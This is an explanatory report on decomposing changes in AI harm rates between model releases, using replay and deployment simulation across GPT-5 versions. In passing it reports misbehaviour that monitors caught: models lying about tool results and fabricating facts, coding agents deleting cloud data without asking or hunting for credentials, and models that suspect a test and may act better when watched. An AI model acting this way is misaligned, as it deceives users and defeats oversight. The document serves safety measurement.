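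Almost all the harm from the voice feature falls in the last part. Counting it as a composition effect could be wrong, because nobody knows how the old model would have handled voice prompts. If its responses would have been harmless, all of that harm comes from the change in model. Trigger phrases cause the same error, because the split attributes a fault that only the new model has to the prompts. It is safer to report the last part separately than to count all of it as a composition effect.

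Cai and colleagues tested their method on US census data by training a model to predict whether people had jobs, using only people aged 25 or under, and then applying it to the general population. Accuracy fell by 17.4 percentage points, with 17.2 of them in the last part of the split. When the training data included older people but overrepresented those aged 25 or under, accuracy fell by about 7.5 points, with 2.0 in the first part, 0.3 in the middle and 5.2 in the last.

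The middle part was close to zero in both cases, as it should be, because only the mix of ages had changed. Cai and colleagues knew this because they had created the shift themselves, but a developer who has just replaced a model can't assume that responses to unmatched prompts stayed the same. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) has since adapted the three-part formula to consumer panels made up of language models.

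### When a learned representation helps

Sometimes overlap fails only because the description includes details that don't matter. In *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, Gui and Veitch (2022) study questions such as whether a polite complaint gets a faster response than a rude one. A fair comparison has to account for the complaint's topic and other content. But the full text also shows whether the complaint is polite, so the probability of politeness given the text is always 0 or 1.

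One method reduces each text to two numbers, the predicted outcome if the text is polite and the predicted outcome if it is rude. It then estimates the probability that the text is polite from those two numbers alone, and combines regression with weighting as usual. The two numbers keep the information that matters to the outcome and drop clues that only reveal the tone.

For prompts, the two numbers would be the predicted chances that the old and new models give a harmful answer. A question about a film released last week can't appear in last year's logs, but thousands of old questions about films may match it on both numbers.

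Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes, where the true effect was either 0 or 1. Across eight settings, the average bias was between 0.002 and 0.114, compared with 0.076 to 0.563 when they used the predictions without weighting. But their 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 57% to 87% of the time, probably because the predicted outcomes weren't accurate enough. Rare harms would make this worse, because a model trained on 84 harmful outputs can easily give the same score to two prompts with very different risks.

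A simpler approach is to remove text that reveals which model received the prompt before computing the embedding. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) recommends masking the words that define the treatment, which restores overlap while keeping the rest of the text available for adjustment. In chat logs, an analyst could mask dates and product names. Masking is safe only if the masked words don't affect harm. The model's earlier replies are a difficult case because they reveal which model wrote them and also influence what it writes next.

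Forcing the two periods to look alike can backfire. Cai and colleagues compared two ways of training a classifier for satellite images, using images from before 2013 for training and images from 2016 onward for testing. One was ordinary training. The other, called DANN, looks for features that don't reveal which of the two sets an image came from. The accuracy lost, in percentage points, split as follows:

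| Part of the loss | Ordinary training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Training images to shared images | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Changed relation between features and labels | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Shared images to test images | 4.6 | 1.5 |

DANN made the images overlap better, but the total loss hardly changed. Its features no longer captured much of the shift, which showed up instead as a change in how features relate to labels. With prompts, the same mistake would count a composition effect as a response effect. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that reducing text to a numerical representation almost inevitably loses information, so improving overlap on an embedding may weaken ignorability.

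A learned representation therefore helps when the new prompts differ from the old ones only in ways that don't affect harm. It can't help with a new file type or a truly new jailbreak, because the old logs don't contain the evidence needed to predict the old model's answers. The developer can get that evidence only by running the old model on the new prompts.

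## What does replaying the same prompts through both models settle?

A developer can observe the counterfactual that wage economists can only estimate, because a language model can answer any input, even one written after the model left service. Replay means feeding logged inputs to a chosen model and grading the new outputs. Replaying the new prompts through the old model measures R(old, new), and subtracting that from the new model's harm rate on the same prompts gives the response effect.

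### Why replay needs neither weights nor overlap

The developer draws a random sample of n prefixes from the new period, each with its system prompt, memory and files. The old model writes a reply to each one, and the grader labels the reply yᵢ as 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not. Then

R(old, new) ≈ (1 / n) × Σ yᵢ

The prefixes already come from the new population, so they don't need weights. Overlap isn't necessary either, because the old logs don't have to contain anything like them. Ignorability holds because the old model receives the whole input instead of a summary of it. In the chemistry example, the old model would answer the actual ill-intended requests, and the result would be the true 0.6%, even if the developer didn't know that users' intentions had changed.

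Replaying the prompts works only if the old model still runs, the replay reproduces the live service's inputs and serving environment, and the same grader labels both models' outputs.

The choice of prompts also matters. If the new model has a fault that depends on a trigger phrase missing from the old logs, replaying new prompts can expose it, because the old model would answer the same phrase harmlessly.

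Replay removes the bias from mismatched prompts, but much of the noise remains. In the chat example, with 200,000 new prompts and one reply per prompt from each model, the response effect of 1.5 per 100,000 has a standard error of about 8.3, compared with 9.8 under reweighting. Replay also lets the developer generate more replies to each prompt. Ten from each model would cut the standard error to about 2.6 if prompts of the same kind are equally risky, but the reduction would be smaller if a few prompts account for most of the risk. Distinguishing 1.5 from zero would still take about 24 million graded replies from each model.

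### An early test with fixed questions

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI offered both versions of each model through its API. The researchers kept the default system prompt and set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to 0.1.

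The researchers asked both models 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly. GPT-4 answered 21% of them directly in March and 5% in June. When the researchers added a popular jailbreak to each question, GPT-4's rate fell from 78% to 31%. GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8% on the plain questions and fell from 100% to 96% with the jailbreak, though changes that small in 100 questions could be chance.

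Chen and colleagues also checked how much the answers varied when the model stayed the same. On 1,506 questions from opinion polls, 27% of GPT-3.5's opinions changed between March and June. Two runs of the March version disagreed on only 2.8%, and two runs of the June version on 7.0%, so randomness can't explain most of the change.

The result that attracted the most attention, in the first version of Chen and colleagues' paper, was that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying primes had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, which many readers took as proof that GPT-4 had become worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so the right answer was always yes. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that neither version was checking for divisors, because the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost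 always guessed "composite".

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own, and GPT-4's accuracy became 84.0% in March and 51.1% in June. If the March version's score on primes was the same as before, it got about 70% of these composites right, and the June version got nearly all of them. Only about 11% of the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, the range of the test, are prime. The two versions' accuracy on different mixes would therefore be:

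| Numbers in the test | March GPT-4 | June GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| All prime | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Half prime, half composite | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Drawn at random from the range (estimated) | 73% | 89% |

On randomly drawn numbers, the June version would score about 16 percentage points higher. It still wouldn't be good at arithmetic, since a program that always answered "composite" would also score 89%.

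Holding the prompts fixed removes the composition effect, but the response effect still depends on which prompts the tester chooses. The March and June versions differ in opposite directions on primes and composites, as the two models in the chat example do on role-play and advice. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou called it very difficult to say whether either model was improving or declining in general. A test on more ordinary questions showed much smaller changes. *ChatLog* (2023) repeatedly put questions from 21 benchmarks to ChatGPT, and according to Chen and colleagues, most of the shifts it found on common benchmarks were below 5%.

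Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a model's capabilities, which they expect to stay largely the same, from its behavior, which fine-tuning can change a lot. A harm rate measures behavior, so a drop in direct answers to sensitive questions can be a real response effect even if the model knows as much about the subject as before. To learn how much that drop matters in deployment, the tester needs questions in the proportions users ask them.

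### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues get those proportions from real traffic. They replay conversations from OpenAI's current model through one that it has not yet released, and use the result to forecast the new model's harm rates. They call the method deployment simulation:

1. Sample user messages uniformly from recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and discard the rest.
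2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior with an automated audit.
4. Write a grading prompt for each kind of misbehavior to be tracked, stop editing it, and measure how often the grader finds that kind.
5. After the release, apply the same grading prompts to live traffic and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, dating from between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 20 categories, 11 are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or advice on violent crime. Most of the other nine are kinds of deception, such as making up a tool's results.

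The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before its release in March 2026, then revised them in April after improving the simulation. They had not yet looked at the live results, so the revised forecasts were blind to the outcome, though they were not made before release.

This procedure measures R(new, old), so replaying the old model on the same prefixes would complete the comparison of 40 with 42 in the chat example. Measuring R(old, new) has to wait until the new prompts arrive.

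### How good were the forecasts?

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes in the disallowed-content categories, where a large change means that the live rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The exception was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where the simulation predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 turns.

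OpenAI's existing test got 7 of the 13 right. It consists of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave, so it has the same weakness as a test of only primes. Three of its six failures were for extremism, where it found no unsafe replies from any of the models and so couldn't predict a change in either direction. Without those three cases, the simulation would score 9 out of 10 and the existing test 7, a smaller gap. With the smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing test in 16.

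Predicting the size of a rate is harder than predicting whether it will rise or fall. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so the forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be 15 or about 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

Williams and colleagues had also predicted that the simulation would beat the simplest possible forecast for GPT-5.4, which was that each category's rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2, but it did not. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of harmful outputs that occurred. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66). One of the GPT-5.2 rates had originally contained a copying error that favored the simulation. The p-value before they corrected it was 0.20, so their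 conclusion would have been the same.

A few common kinds of deception dominate that average. For lying about tools, the simulation forecast 198.2 cases per 100,000 turns. The actual rate was 206.8, and GPT-5.2's was 65.0. For fabricated facts, the simulation forecast 127.2, but the actual rate was 322.3, closer to GPT-5.2's 267.7. The forecast was closer than GPT-5.2's rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less.

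This result is weaker for replay than the high score on direction suggests, but it doesn't directly test how well replay measures a response effect, because a forecast also has to assume that the prompts won't change. The "no change" forecast also has an advantage, because GPT-5.2's rates came from the live service, with its real tools and software, which the simulation had to imitate.

### Splitting the forecast error

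Williams and colleagues separated the effect of the prompts from the effect of the imitation by replaying GPT-5.4 a second time, on prefixes from its own deployment. Write R* for a rate measured in replay and R for one measured on the live service. The total error, as a ratio, is then

R(new, new) / R*(new, old) = [R(new, new) / R*(new, new)] × [R*(new, new) / R*(new, old)]

The first bracket, the environment error, compares live and replayed rates for the same model and the same population of prefixes, so it would be 1, apart from chance, if the replay were perfect. The second, the prefix error, compares the new model's replayed rates on new and old prefixes, with the environment fixed. The two errors can partly cancel if one raises the rate and the other lowers it.

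The environment caused the largest errors. The worst was for calculator hacking, a misuse of the browser tool, where the forecast was about 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect environment, the worst forecast in any category would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore have lowered the calculator-hacking rate by a factor of at least eight.

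The prefix error is also a composition effect, written as a ratio, because only the prefixes differ. So from GPT-5.2's deployment in December and January to GPT-5.4's in March, the shift in prefixes changed each category's rate by a factor of at most about 2.5. That figure may include some chance variation, because a category with a rate of 1 per 100,000 produces only about two cases in 200,000 conversations.

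An environment error can badly distort a split if the developer compares a live rate with a replayed one. Suppose the replay environment in the chat example suppresses a third of harmful outputs. The old model's replayed rate on the new prompts is then 46 per 100,000 instead of 69. Subtracting it from the new model's live rate of 70.5 gives a response effect of 24.5, when the true effect is 1.5. If the developer replays both models instead, the rates are 47 for the new model and 46 for the old, and the response effect is 1, which is a little too small but has the right sign.

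Replaying the prompts through both models is probably part of why the simulation predicted directions better than rates. To predict a direction, Williams and colleagues compared the two models' simulated rates, so an error that affected both equally would cancel out. But if only one model habitually misuses the browser, a flaw in the simulated browser changes only that model's rate, so the error doesn't cancel.

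A developer should therefore first replay each model on its own logged prefixes and compare the resulting harm rate with the rate in the logs. This test takes few resources and immediately reveals Williams and colleagues' calculator-hacking error. If the two rates disagree, the developer needs to fix the environment before trusting any comparison between models.

### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

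It may be impossible to reconstruct everything outside the conversation that a coding agent could have touched. Letting an unreleased model work on live systems instead would risk the damage the test is meant to predict, such as deleted data or leaked passwords.

Williams and colleagues' solution is to have a second language model play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, the simulator writes what the command might have returned. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, and supplied the simulator with several aids:

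- the original conversation, so that an identical command gets an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
- a database of earlier commands and their results
- read-only access to network services

The simulator can also use the original conversation to reproduce tool failures, such as a service that was temporarily unavailable. These failures matter for harm rates because agents often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly.

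To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when the simulator had all of them. A score of 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. When they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, the rates of misaligned behavior were close to the live rates. This is better evidence of realism than the first test, because a continuation can look real to a language model and still lead the agent to behave differently.

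The aids may not help both models equally, though. A model gets recorded results when it repeats the original agent's commands but depends more on invented ones when it takes a different route, so the replayed environment is less accurate for whichever model departs further from the logs.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applied this method to 54,218 tasks from employees' use of Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra each continued every task from the same point. A monitor flagged seriously misaligned behavior, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 73 of Sol's continuations and 34 of Astra's. Astra's rate was lower by 72 per 100,000 tasks. The 95% interval for that difference is about 34 to 109 if the two models never failed on the same task, and narrower if they sometimes did.

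This is a response effect in the strict sense, because the tasks were identical. It reflects the whole service, not just the model, because each model ran with its own system prompt. It is also an average over different kinds of misbehavior. The monitor caught Astra searching for login credentials more often than it caught Sol doing so, though most other kinds of misbehavior were rarer with Astra.

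The replay was less realistic than the one for GPT-5.4. A judge picked Astra's simulated continuation as the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of its continuations, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. A model that suspects a test may behave better, which would exaggerate Astra's advantage. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model mentioned a possible test, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. This suggests that the suspicions the models wrote down don't explain Astra's advantage, but the check can't account for suspicions they didn't write down.

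### Replay without private logs

OpenAI's conversations are private, so Williams and colleagues tested whether outside researchers could use WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. The team regenerated the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models and compared the harm rates with those from live traffic.

Forecasts from the WildChat replay were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models had the lower rate in a category 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable to settle the comparison in any one category.

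*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the same rate on WildChat prompts as in the live service, although nobody could have seen that behavior when the WildChat conversations took place. Old prompts can therefore still expose a new model's faults.

In six categories that mostly concern work with tools, such as claiming to have finished a task, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. They also report an average error of only 3.6 times across all the misalignment categories, which is compatible with the first figure only if the two use different kinds of average. A few extreme cases may account for much of the 37. WildChat's poor results here aren't surprising, because about two-thirds of the conversations in their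 sample had no more than two user messages, and few involved anything like an agent's work.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's written reasoning either, and grading some categories depends on it. For example, a grader can more easily tell that a model hid its doubts if those doubts appear in the reasoning. Without the reasoning, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

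An outsider can replay WildChat's public prompts through both models to measure the response effect for WildChat's users, though the effect may differ for a company's current users. Measuring the composition effect requires prompts from both periods of the company's service, which an outsider doesn't have.

### Old models, later turns and changing files

A developer that plans to use replay has to keep the old model and its serving environment working. Outsiders depend on the company to keep offering the old model. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2023 that OpenAI kept its snapshots available for only a few months, and researchers can't repeat an experiment like Chen and colleagues' once a snapshot is withdrawn. They can avoid this problem by keeping their own copies of models whose weights are public.

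Even with the old model intact, a replay months later takes place under different conditions. A web search returns newer pages, a linked document has new text, and a user may have deleted the file they were asking about. The developer can reduce these differences by having the old model answer a random sample of new prompts as they arrive, without showing its replies to anyone. Both models then receive the same files and search results. Any command that would change something, such as sending an email, still has to go to a simulated tool.

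Conversations raise a different problem, because replay usually regenerates only one reply. Suppose a user has exchanged ten messages with the new model and is becoming convinced that a neighbor is spying on them. The developer then has the old model write the next reply. This shows how the old model would continue a conversation that the new model had shaped, but not whether the conversation would have gone that far with the old model. It also doesn't show how the user would have reacted to the old model's reply.

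Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts in preliminary experiments. That suggests leaving out the extra turns matters little for their average rates, which come from graders that judge one reply at a time. The result is less reassuring for harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence. A developer can restrict the replay to first messages, before any model has replied, but it then learns nothing about long conversations.

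Replay is also no better than ordinary logs for finding very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so for that behavior it still relies on tests that deliberately provoke the model.

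## What does the split show for successive GPT-5 releases?

Williams and colleagues published enough live and replayed rates to split the change in harm rate at two OpenAI releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 and from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. They used these rates to judge their forecasts and don't report a split, so the splits here are new calculations from their data. The clearest result is that ChatGPT produced more sexual content after GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1, even though GPT-5.2 had produced less than GPT-5.1 on the old conversations.

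### Which rates are available

For nine kinds of disallowed content, the paper's appendix lists the live rate before and after each release, along with a pair of replayed rates. The first of the pair appears to be the old model replayed on its own prefixes, and the second the new model on those same prefixes. The entry for the next release then supplies the new model on its own prefixes. For hate, the rates per 100,000 turns are:

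| | GPT-5's prefixes | GPT-5.1's prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, replayed | 12.2 | unpublished |
| GPT-5.1, replayed | 20.2 | 37.9 |
| Live service | 11.4 (GPT-5) | 38.0 (GPT-5.1) |

This reading is an inference, because the appendix doesn't label the prefixes behind each number. The reading is more certain for the second number of each pair. For GPT-5.4, that number matches a separate list of forecasts, which the paper describes as GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's prefixes. The reading of the first number relies on GPT-5.1, which has a rate of 20.2 in one entry and 37.9 in the next, so the two rates must come from different runs. The paper's chart for GPT-5.1 shows only two replays, one on GPT-5's prefixes and one on GPT-5.1's own.

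The chart for GPT-5.2 also includes a replay on GPT-5's prefixes, so its first number could come from that replay. That would be odd in a comparison with GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's prefixes. Neither chart shows GPT-5 on its own prefixes, but the study included no earlier model that could have supplied others.

### A split with a remainder

Write R for a live rate and R* for a replayed one, as before. The live change is then the sum of three terms:

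R(new, new) − R(old, old) = [R*(new, old) − R*(old, old)] + [R*(new, new) − R*(new, old)] + {[R(new, new) − R*(new, new)] − [R(old, old) − R*(old, old)]}

The first bracket is the response effect on the old prefixes. The second is the prefix effect under the new model, which approximates the composition effect. The remainder, in braces, is the gap between live and replayed rates for the new model minus the same gap for the old model. It would be zero if the replay were off by the same amount for both models.

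For hate, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1:

- Live change: 38.0 − 11.4 = 26.6
- Response effect: 20.2 − 12.2 = 8.0
- Prefix effect: 37.9 − 20.2 = 17.7
- Remainder: (38.0 − 37.9) − (11.4 − 12.2) = 0.9

About two-thirds of the rise in hate came with the new prefixes, and less than a third came from the new model's responses to the old prefixes.

Each of the first three models contributed about 200,000 live conversations. If the replays were the same size, a rate of r per 100,000 has a standard error of about √(r/2), and a sum or difference of several rates has a standard error of √(half their total). For the response effect on hate, that is √((12.2 + 20.2) / 2) = 4.0. Four of the splits, with standard errors after the ± sign, are:

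| Per 100,000 turns | Live change | Response effect | Prefix effect | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, GPT-5 to 5.1 | +26.6 ± 5.0 | +8.0 ± 4.0 | +17.7 ± 5.4 | +0.9 ± 7.1 |
| Harassment, GPT-5 to 5.1 | +38.4 ± 7.2 | +11.1 ± 5.7 | −4.4 ± 6.0 | +31.7 ± 9.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | +5.2 ± 4.7 | −8.6 ± 3.2 | +20.0 ± 4.0 | −6.2 ± 6.5 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | +35.7 ± 8.4 | −18.4 ± 6.9 | +62.5 ± 8.3 | −8.4 ± 12.2 |

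The prefix effects for hate, violent wrongdoing and sexual content are 3.3, 5.0 and 7.5 standard errors from zero, and the remainder for harassment is 3.5 standard errors from zero, so chance is a poor explanation for any of them. The response effects are less certain. Those for hate and harassment are right at the usual 95% threshold, and the two for GPT-5.2 are about 2.7 standard errors from zero.

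These standard errors are too small if a few users account for many of the harmful outputs. They may be somewhat too large for the response effect, because both models answered the same prefixes.

### Better on old conversations, worse in deployment

On GPT-5.1's prefixes, the replayed rate of sexual content fell from 56.2 with GPT-5.1 to 37.8 with GPT-5.2. On GPT-5.2's own prefixes, GPT-5.2's rate was 100.3, and the live rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7. Someone who saw only the live rate would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was worse, although it did better than GPT-5.1 on the old conversations.

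The split suggests that the simulation's forecast for sexual content failed because the prefixes changed, and that the simulation may still have measured the response effect correctly.

Violent wrongdoing (helping with violent crime) follows the same pattern. The replayed rate fell from 14.8 to 6.2 on the old prefixes and was 26.2 on the new ones. But the live increase of 5.2 is barely larger than its standard error, so the live rate may not have risen. There is clearer evidence that two large effects in opposite directions nearly cancelled out.

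GPT-5.2's response effect is negative in all nine categories. This is consistent with OpenAI's older test, in which unsafe replies fell from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 in eight categories and neither model gave any in the ninth, extremism. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 in the same eight categories, so the test doesn't always favor a newer model, even though it was built from prompts that earlier models had handled badly.

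The weak point is the replay of GPT-5.2 on GPT-5.1's prefixes, because its harm rate is added in calculating the response effect and subtracted in calculating the prefix effect. If that run missed a third of the harmful outputs, the true rate for sexual content would be 56.7 instead of 37.8. The response effect would then change from −18.4 to +0.5, eliminating the improvement, while the prefix effect would fall from +62.5 to +43.6. The run would have to have missed 62% of harmful outputs to eliminate the prefix effect. In five of the nine categories, this run gave the lowest of the three replayed rates, which could reflect an undercount or a real improvement.

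### The other fourteen splits

The remaining categories change less in absolute terms. "Violence" here means graphic depictions of it.

| Per 100,000 turns | Live change | Response effect | Prefix effect | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5 to 5.1** | | | | |
| Extremism | +1.9 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | +7.0 | +1.6 | +8.0 | −2.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | −15.5 | −11.8 | +0.5 | −4.2 |
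| Violence | +3.6 | +4.7 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | −7.4 | −6.6 | +9.1 | −9.9 |
| Sexual content | −16.4 | +6.6 | −8.8 | −14.2 |
| Self-harm | −0.1 | +0.4 | +1.1 | −1.6 |
| **GPT-5.1 to 5.2** | | | | |
| Extremism | −1.2 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Hate | −20.2 | −10.3 | −13.3 | +3.4 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | −10.4 | −8.1 | −2.6 | +0.3 |
| Sexual content involving minors | −2.2 | −2.7 | −2.6 | +3.1 |
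| Harassment | −14.4 | −5.0 | +8.4 | −17.8 |
| Self-harm | −0.5 | −6.0 | +4.9 | +0.6 |
| Violence | +0.1 | −4.4 | +3.9 | +0.6 |

Across all 18 splits, 11 of the 54 terms are more than two standard errors from zero, whereas chance alone would produce two or three. Six of the 11 are prefix effects, four are response effects and one is a remainder. The clearest response effect from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is the fall in violent wrongdoing, which accounts for about three-quarters of the live decrease.

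The live self-harm rate changed little when GPT-5.2 arrived, from 5.5 to 5.0, but there were larger effects in opposite directions. The response effect was −6.0 and the prefix effect was +4.9, both more than two standard errors from zero. The counts are tiny, though. GPT-5.2's replayed rate of 1.3 on the old prefixes corresponds to only two or three harmful replies in 200,000.

### What the remainder contains

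Harassment more than doubled on the live service when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, but the remainder accounts for over four-fifths of the increase. The live rate was 4.5 above the replayed one for GPT-5 and 36.2 above it for GPT-5.1. Something in the live service, or in how OpenAI measured it, affected GPT-5.1 much more than GPT-5. The published rates don't show whether the cause was a system prompt, a difference in sampling or something else.

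Missing safety filters are unlikely to explain the gap between replayed and live rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that its replays capture only the model's own behavior, without the other layers of protection, so live rates should be lower than replayed ones. For harassment, live rates were higher for all three models.

### Why the prefix effect is not just a change in users

A prefix includes the model's earlier replies, so a new model changes the prefixes even if users start their conversations exactly as before. The hate figures fit this explanation, since the response and prefix effects both rose with GPT-5.1 and both fell with GPT-5.2, as they would if hateful replies early in a conversation led to more later on. But two releases are too few to establish the explanation, and the sexual content figures don't fit it.

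The prefix effect is also a difference between replays that may come from different versions of OpenAI's pipeline. Before GPT-5.4's release, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) predicted that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's outputs would comply with the harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000. After the April update to the pipeline, the forecast was 36.5. The difference of 10.1 has a standard error of about 6.4 if both runs used 200,000 conversations, so chance could explain part of it, but it is nearly as large as the response effect of 11.1 for harassment at the GPT-5.1 release.

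Later changes seem to have mattered more. In April 2026, OpenAI estimated a harassment rate of about 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its next family, at 8.6. But when OpenAI replayed both models in July, it found no significant difference in harassment, so the new model's responses can't explain a more than sixfold drop. Different prefixes might explain some of it, but OpenAI says the pipeline had changed too much to check the April forecasts fairly. An analyst who compared the two published rates would have mistaken a change in measurement for a large improvement.

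The split can also be computed in only one order, because the published data don't include the old model's rate on the new prefixes. For sexual content, the missing figure is GPT-5.1's rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes. If GPT-5.1 had been about 1.5 times as harmful as GPT-5.2 there, as it was on the old prefixes, its rate would have been about 149 per 100,000 turns, and GPT-5.2 would have prevented about 49 harmful outputs per 100,000 turns. If GPT-5.1's rate had been below GPT-5.2's rate of 100.3, GPT-5.2 would have been the more harmful model on the conversations it actually received. A decision to go back to GPT-5.1 would depend on the missing rate, which OpenAI could measure with one more replay.

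### Later releases

The appendix gives no replayed rate for GPT-5.4 on its own prefixes, so the prefix effect and the remainder can't be separated for that release. The response effect on the old prefixes is still available. For hate, it was +10.8 ± 4.4, about half of the live rise of 21.2. For violent wrongdoing, it was −10.3 ± 4.6, and the live rate fell by 9.0. For sexual content, it was −8.2 ± 9.8, but the live rate rose by 21.5, its second increase in a row. For both increases, the replays showed no sign that the new model was worse on its predecessor's conversations.

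For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported the response effect directly. It replayed Sol and GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's prefixes and compared the two replays "to remove the role of confounders" in its pipeline. Only two changes were significant. Sexual content rose by 40%, from about 50 to 70 per 100,000, and unacceptable mental health responses fell by roughly 40%, from about 30 to 20. The test used a 10% significance threshold without correcting for the number of categories, so about one category in ten would appear to change by chance.

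The remainder should be smaller with the newer pipeline. GPT-5.5's replayed rates differed from its live ones by a median factor of 1.2, and OpenAI judged the differences mostly consistent with noise. That helps in measuring the response effect, but a change in prefixes like the one that accompanied GPT-5.2 could still make a forecast wrong.

### Variation within one deployment

Prompts also change while a model is in service, and the median variation in harm rates within a deployment was larger than the median change between adjacent deployments. Williams and colleagues used weekly rates for this comparison. They excluded GPT-5.4, which had only two weeks of data, and any week with less than half the usual amount of data.

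Across the nine kinds of disallowed content and three releases, the live rate changed by a median factor of only about 1.5. Ordinary drift over a few months could therefore produce changes as large as many of these.

Some of the weekly variation may come from OpenAI's updates to system prompts, not from users. A split would count such an update toward the prefix effect if the replay used the system prompt recorded with each conversation, and toward the remainder if it used one fixed system prompt.

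Sampling noise probably exaggerates the weekly variation too. GPT-5's 200,000 conversations cover about 14 weeks, which is about 14,000 a week. If the weekly rates come from that sample, hate, at 11.4 per 100,000, would appear in only one or two conversations in an average week, so a threefold difference between weeks could easily be due to chance. Rates for the most common categories are more reliable. Under GPT-5.2, fabricated facts would appear about 70 times a week, and chance would typically move that count by about 12%.

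Williams and colleagues suggest that sampling only the most recent conversations may improve forecasts. Doing the same for a split would reduce drift but leave fewer harmful outputs to count.

OpenAI could also estimate the drift directly by replaying GPT-5.2 on the first and second halves of its own prefixes in the same environment. With 100,000 conversations in each half and a rate near 100, the difference between the halves would have a standard error of about 14. Drift as large as the 62.5 difference between GPT-5.1's and GPT-5.2's prefixes would be obvious, but a shift of 20 could easily go unnoticed.

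## How much of a measured change can come from the grader?

Every rate in the GPT-5 splits is the share of outputs that a language model labeled harmful, which is not quite the share that were harmful. When harm is rare, the grader's mistakes can outnumber the real cases. If the mistakes are more common on some kinds of prompt, or on one model's answers, they are counted in the composition effect or the response effect.

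### Why false positives dominate at low rates

A grader's sensitivity is the share of truly harmful outputs that it labels harmful. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it labels harmful. Together they give

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Suppose the true rate is 40 per 100,000, the sensitivity is 90% and the false-positive rate is 0.05%. The grader catches 36 of the 40 harmful outputs and wrongly flags about 50 of the 99,960 harmless ones, so the measured rate is 86. More than half of the flags are wrong, even though the grader classifies about 99.95% of outputs correctly. If a new model halves the true rate to 20, the measured rate falls only to 68, a drop of about a fifth.

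Real graders can be much worse than this. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), human annotators flagged 2.4% of a random set of posts. The model Gemma 3 flagged 28% or 55% of the same posts, depending on which examples its instructions contained.

OpenAI's graders must have far lower false-positive rates, because the measured rate includes any false positives. Williams and colleagues measured 3.7 self-harm violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, so the false-positive rate on that traffic was probably not much above 0.004%. But from the measured rate alone, we can't rule out that most of those violations were false positives.

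### A false composition effect

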